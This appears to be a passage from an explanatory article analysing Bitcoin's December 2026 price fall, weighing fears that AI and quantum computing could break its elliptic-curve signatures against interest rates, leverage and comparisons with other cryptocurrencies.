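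Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered held a similar view. He cut his forecast for Bitcoin's price at the end of 2027 from $200,000 to $100,000, which was still roughly double the price at the time. He expected Bitcoin to lose ground to other digital assets until people saw it dealing with the risks from AI and quantum computers. Inquisitr reports his concern that Bitcoin's decentralised decision-making could slow its response.

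Comparing Bitcoin with other coins can help test this explanation. If investors were worried about how slowly Bitcoin changes, Bitcoin should have fallen furthest. A general fear of broken signatures should have hurt most large cryptocurrencies, because they also rely on elliptic curves. If anything, Ether should then have done worse than Bitcoin, because almost every Ethereum account in regular use already shows its public key. Solana, another large network, goes further and uses the public key itself as the address.

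Bitcoin fell further than Ether or Solana in early December. ABC News reports that Ether lost 8% and Solana 13% in the week to 7 December. It puts Bitcoin's loss at 25% in five days, which is probably too high, since it implies a starting price of about $63,500. The fall from $59,000 to $47,600 was 19%, and Reuters reports about 20%. Ether usually falls further than Bitcoin. Earlier in the autumn it had fallen about 1.3 times as far, and at that rate it would have lost roughly 25% in the first week of December.

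The gap looks less impressive over a longer period.

| Period | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October to late November | −26% | −33% |
| Late November to 7 December | −23% | −14% |
| 7 October to 7 December | −43% | −42% |

Bitcoin and Ether lost almost the same share of their value over November and December. Ether had fallen further in November and had less room to fall in December, when it was already at its lowest since the end of 2022, according to IBTimes' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026). Investors may have decided that Bitcoin was the riskier of the two, or Bitcoin may just have caught up with Ether's earlier fall.

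Some smaller tokens rose. NEAR, whose network is marketed as safe from quantum computers, gained nearly 10% in the week of the crash. Algorand and Zcash went up on 3 December. Algorand has used Falcon, a post-quantum signature scheme, to certify its ledger's history since 2022, although its ordinary accounts have relied on an elliptic curve. A buyer looking for a network with a head start on post-quantum cryptography could reasonably have chosen Algorand or NEAR. Zcash's rise is harder to explain this way, because Zcash began as a modified copy of Bitcoin's software and inherited ECDSA. Its buyers might have expected a smaller community to change faster. But it takes much less money to move the price of a small token, and the rise could have had nothing to do with cryptography.

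The comparison therefore gives Winklevoss some support, though less than the one-week figures do. His arithmetic is weaker, because a 40% fall from the 4 November price amounts to about $31,000, and more than 60% of that loss came before the December drop began. Fund withdrawals and falling technology shares in November explain much of that earlier loss, even without doubts about upgrades.

His deadline is also short for a network that took nearly four years to adopt Taproot. If investors thought Bitcoin had to finish within a year, they had good reason to doubt it could.

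### Interest rates and a weak November

In a memo to clients on 7 December headed "Is the fairytale over?", Deutsche Bank blamed the fall partly on the threat that AI and quantum computing posed to Bitcoin's cryptography, and partly on investors' expectations that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. Deutsche Bank added that Bitcoin was still worth nearly three times as much as in early 2023.

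Expected interest rate rises can lower Bitcoin's price, but they don't explain an overnight fall of almost 14%. News about rates also affects shares, and on the morning of 3 December the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down only 0.6%. European share indices had hardly moved. Fawad Razaqzada, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, thought the fall in crypto was making investors, already cautious about the prospect of higher rates, warier of other risky assets.

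Other analysts emphasised problems that began before December. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the data company Trading Economics, which named fear about encryption as the immediate cause and said that October's Binance theft, uncertainty over US regulation and the Federal Reserve had made the decline worse. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) also describes a downward trend since the theft. However, Bitcoin had almost recovered from the theft by 4 November, so the trend was not steady.

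Bitcoin had lost nearly a quarter of its value in November, which helps explain how far the price fell once the selling began. The loss had left many people who had borrowed to buy bitcoin close to the point where an exchange would sell their holdings. People who had held on through November also had less reason to wait for the price to recover once they read about a threat to Bitcoin's signatures. The same warnings might have done less damage in August, when the price was rising.

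### What had changed since October

Drake's October warning was widely publicized but hardly moved Bitcoin's price. He had based it on mathematics unrelated to wallets, so an investor could accept every result in OpenAI's release and still think elliptic curves were safe. In December, the US government, British officials and the companies that had made the discoveries all confirmed weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

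In October, Yehuda Lindell of Coinbase had drawn reassurance from the public record, which contained no attack on Bitcoin's wallet signatures. There was still no published attack in December, but that was less reassuring now that two companies had said they were holding back findings about some widely used cryptography.

Bitcoin holders had very little information to act on. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) describes executives contradicting one another about the danger and cites Axios's warning that the AI industry has a growing "cry wolf problem". People who can't tell how large a risk is may sell just to stop worrying about it, especially if they expect others to sell.

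If investors expected a break to cut the price by 80%, then by the simple calculation from October, a 20% fall would match a rise of 25 percentage points in the perceived probability of a break. It seems unlikely that so many people changed their minds that much over notices that named no algorithm. More likely, a smaller change in beliefs started the selling, and borrowed money and the fear of other sellers added to it.

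Banks and technology companies depend on the same kinds of cryptography, but their shares didn't crash. Brent Donnelly, president of the analytics firm Spectra Markets, told Reuters that this was a moment "when centralization has benefits", because a hacked bank deposit would still be there the next day. Investors seem to have agreed with Qureshi, who said in October that the rest of the world could recover from a break more easily than crypto could. Some bought shares in cybersecurity companies, expecting those companies' customers to spend more.

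The official reassurance was also less useful to Bitcoin's owners than to most people. Officials said that NIST's post-quantum standards were sound and that the public faced no immediate threat, but Bitcoin doesn't use those standards and would need years to replace its signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they could do so without anyone else's agreement.
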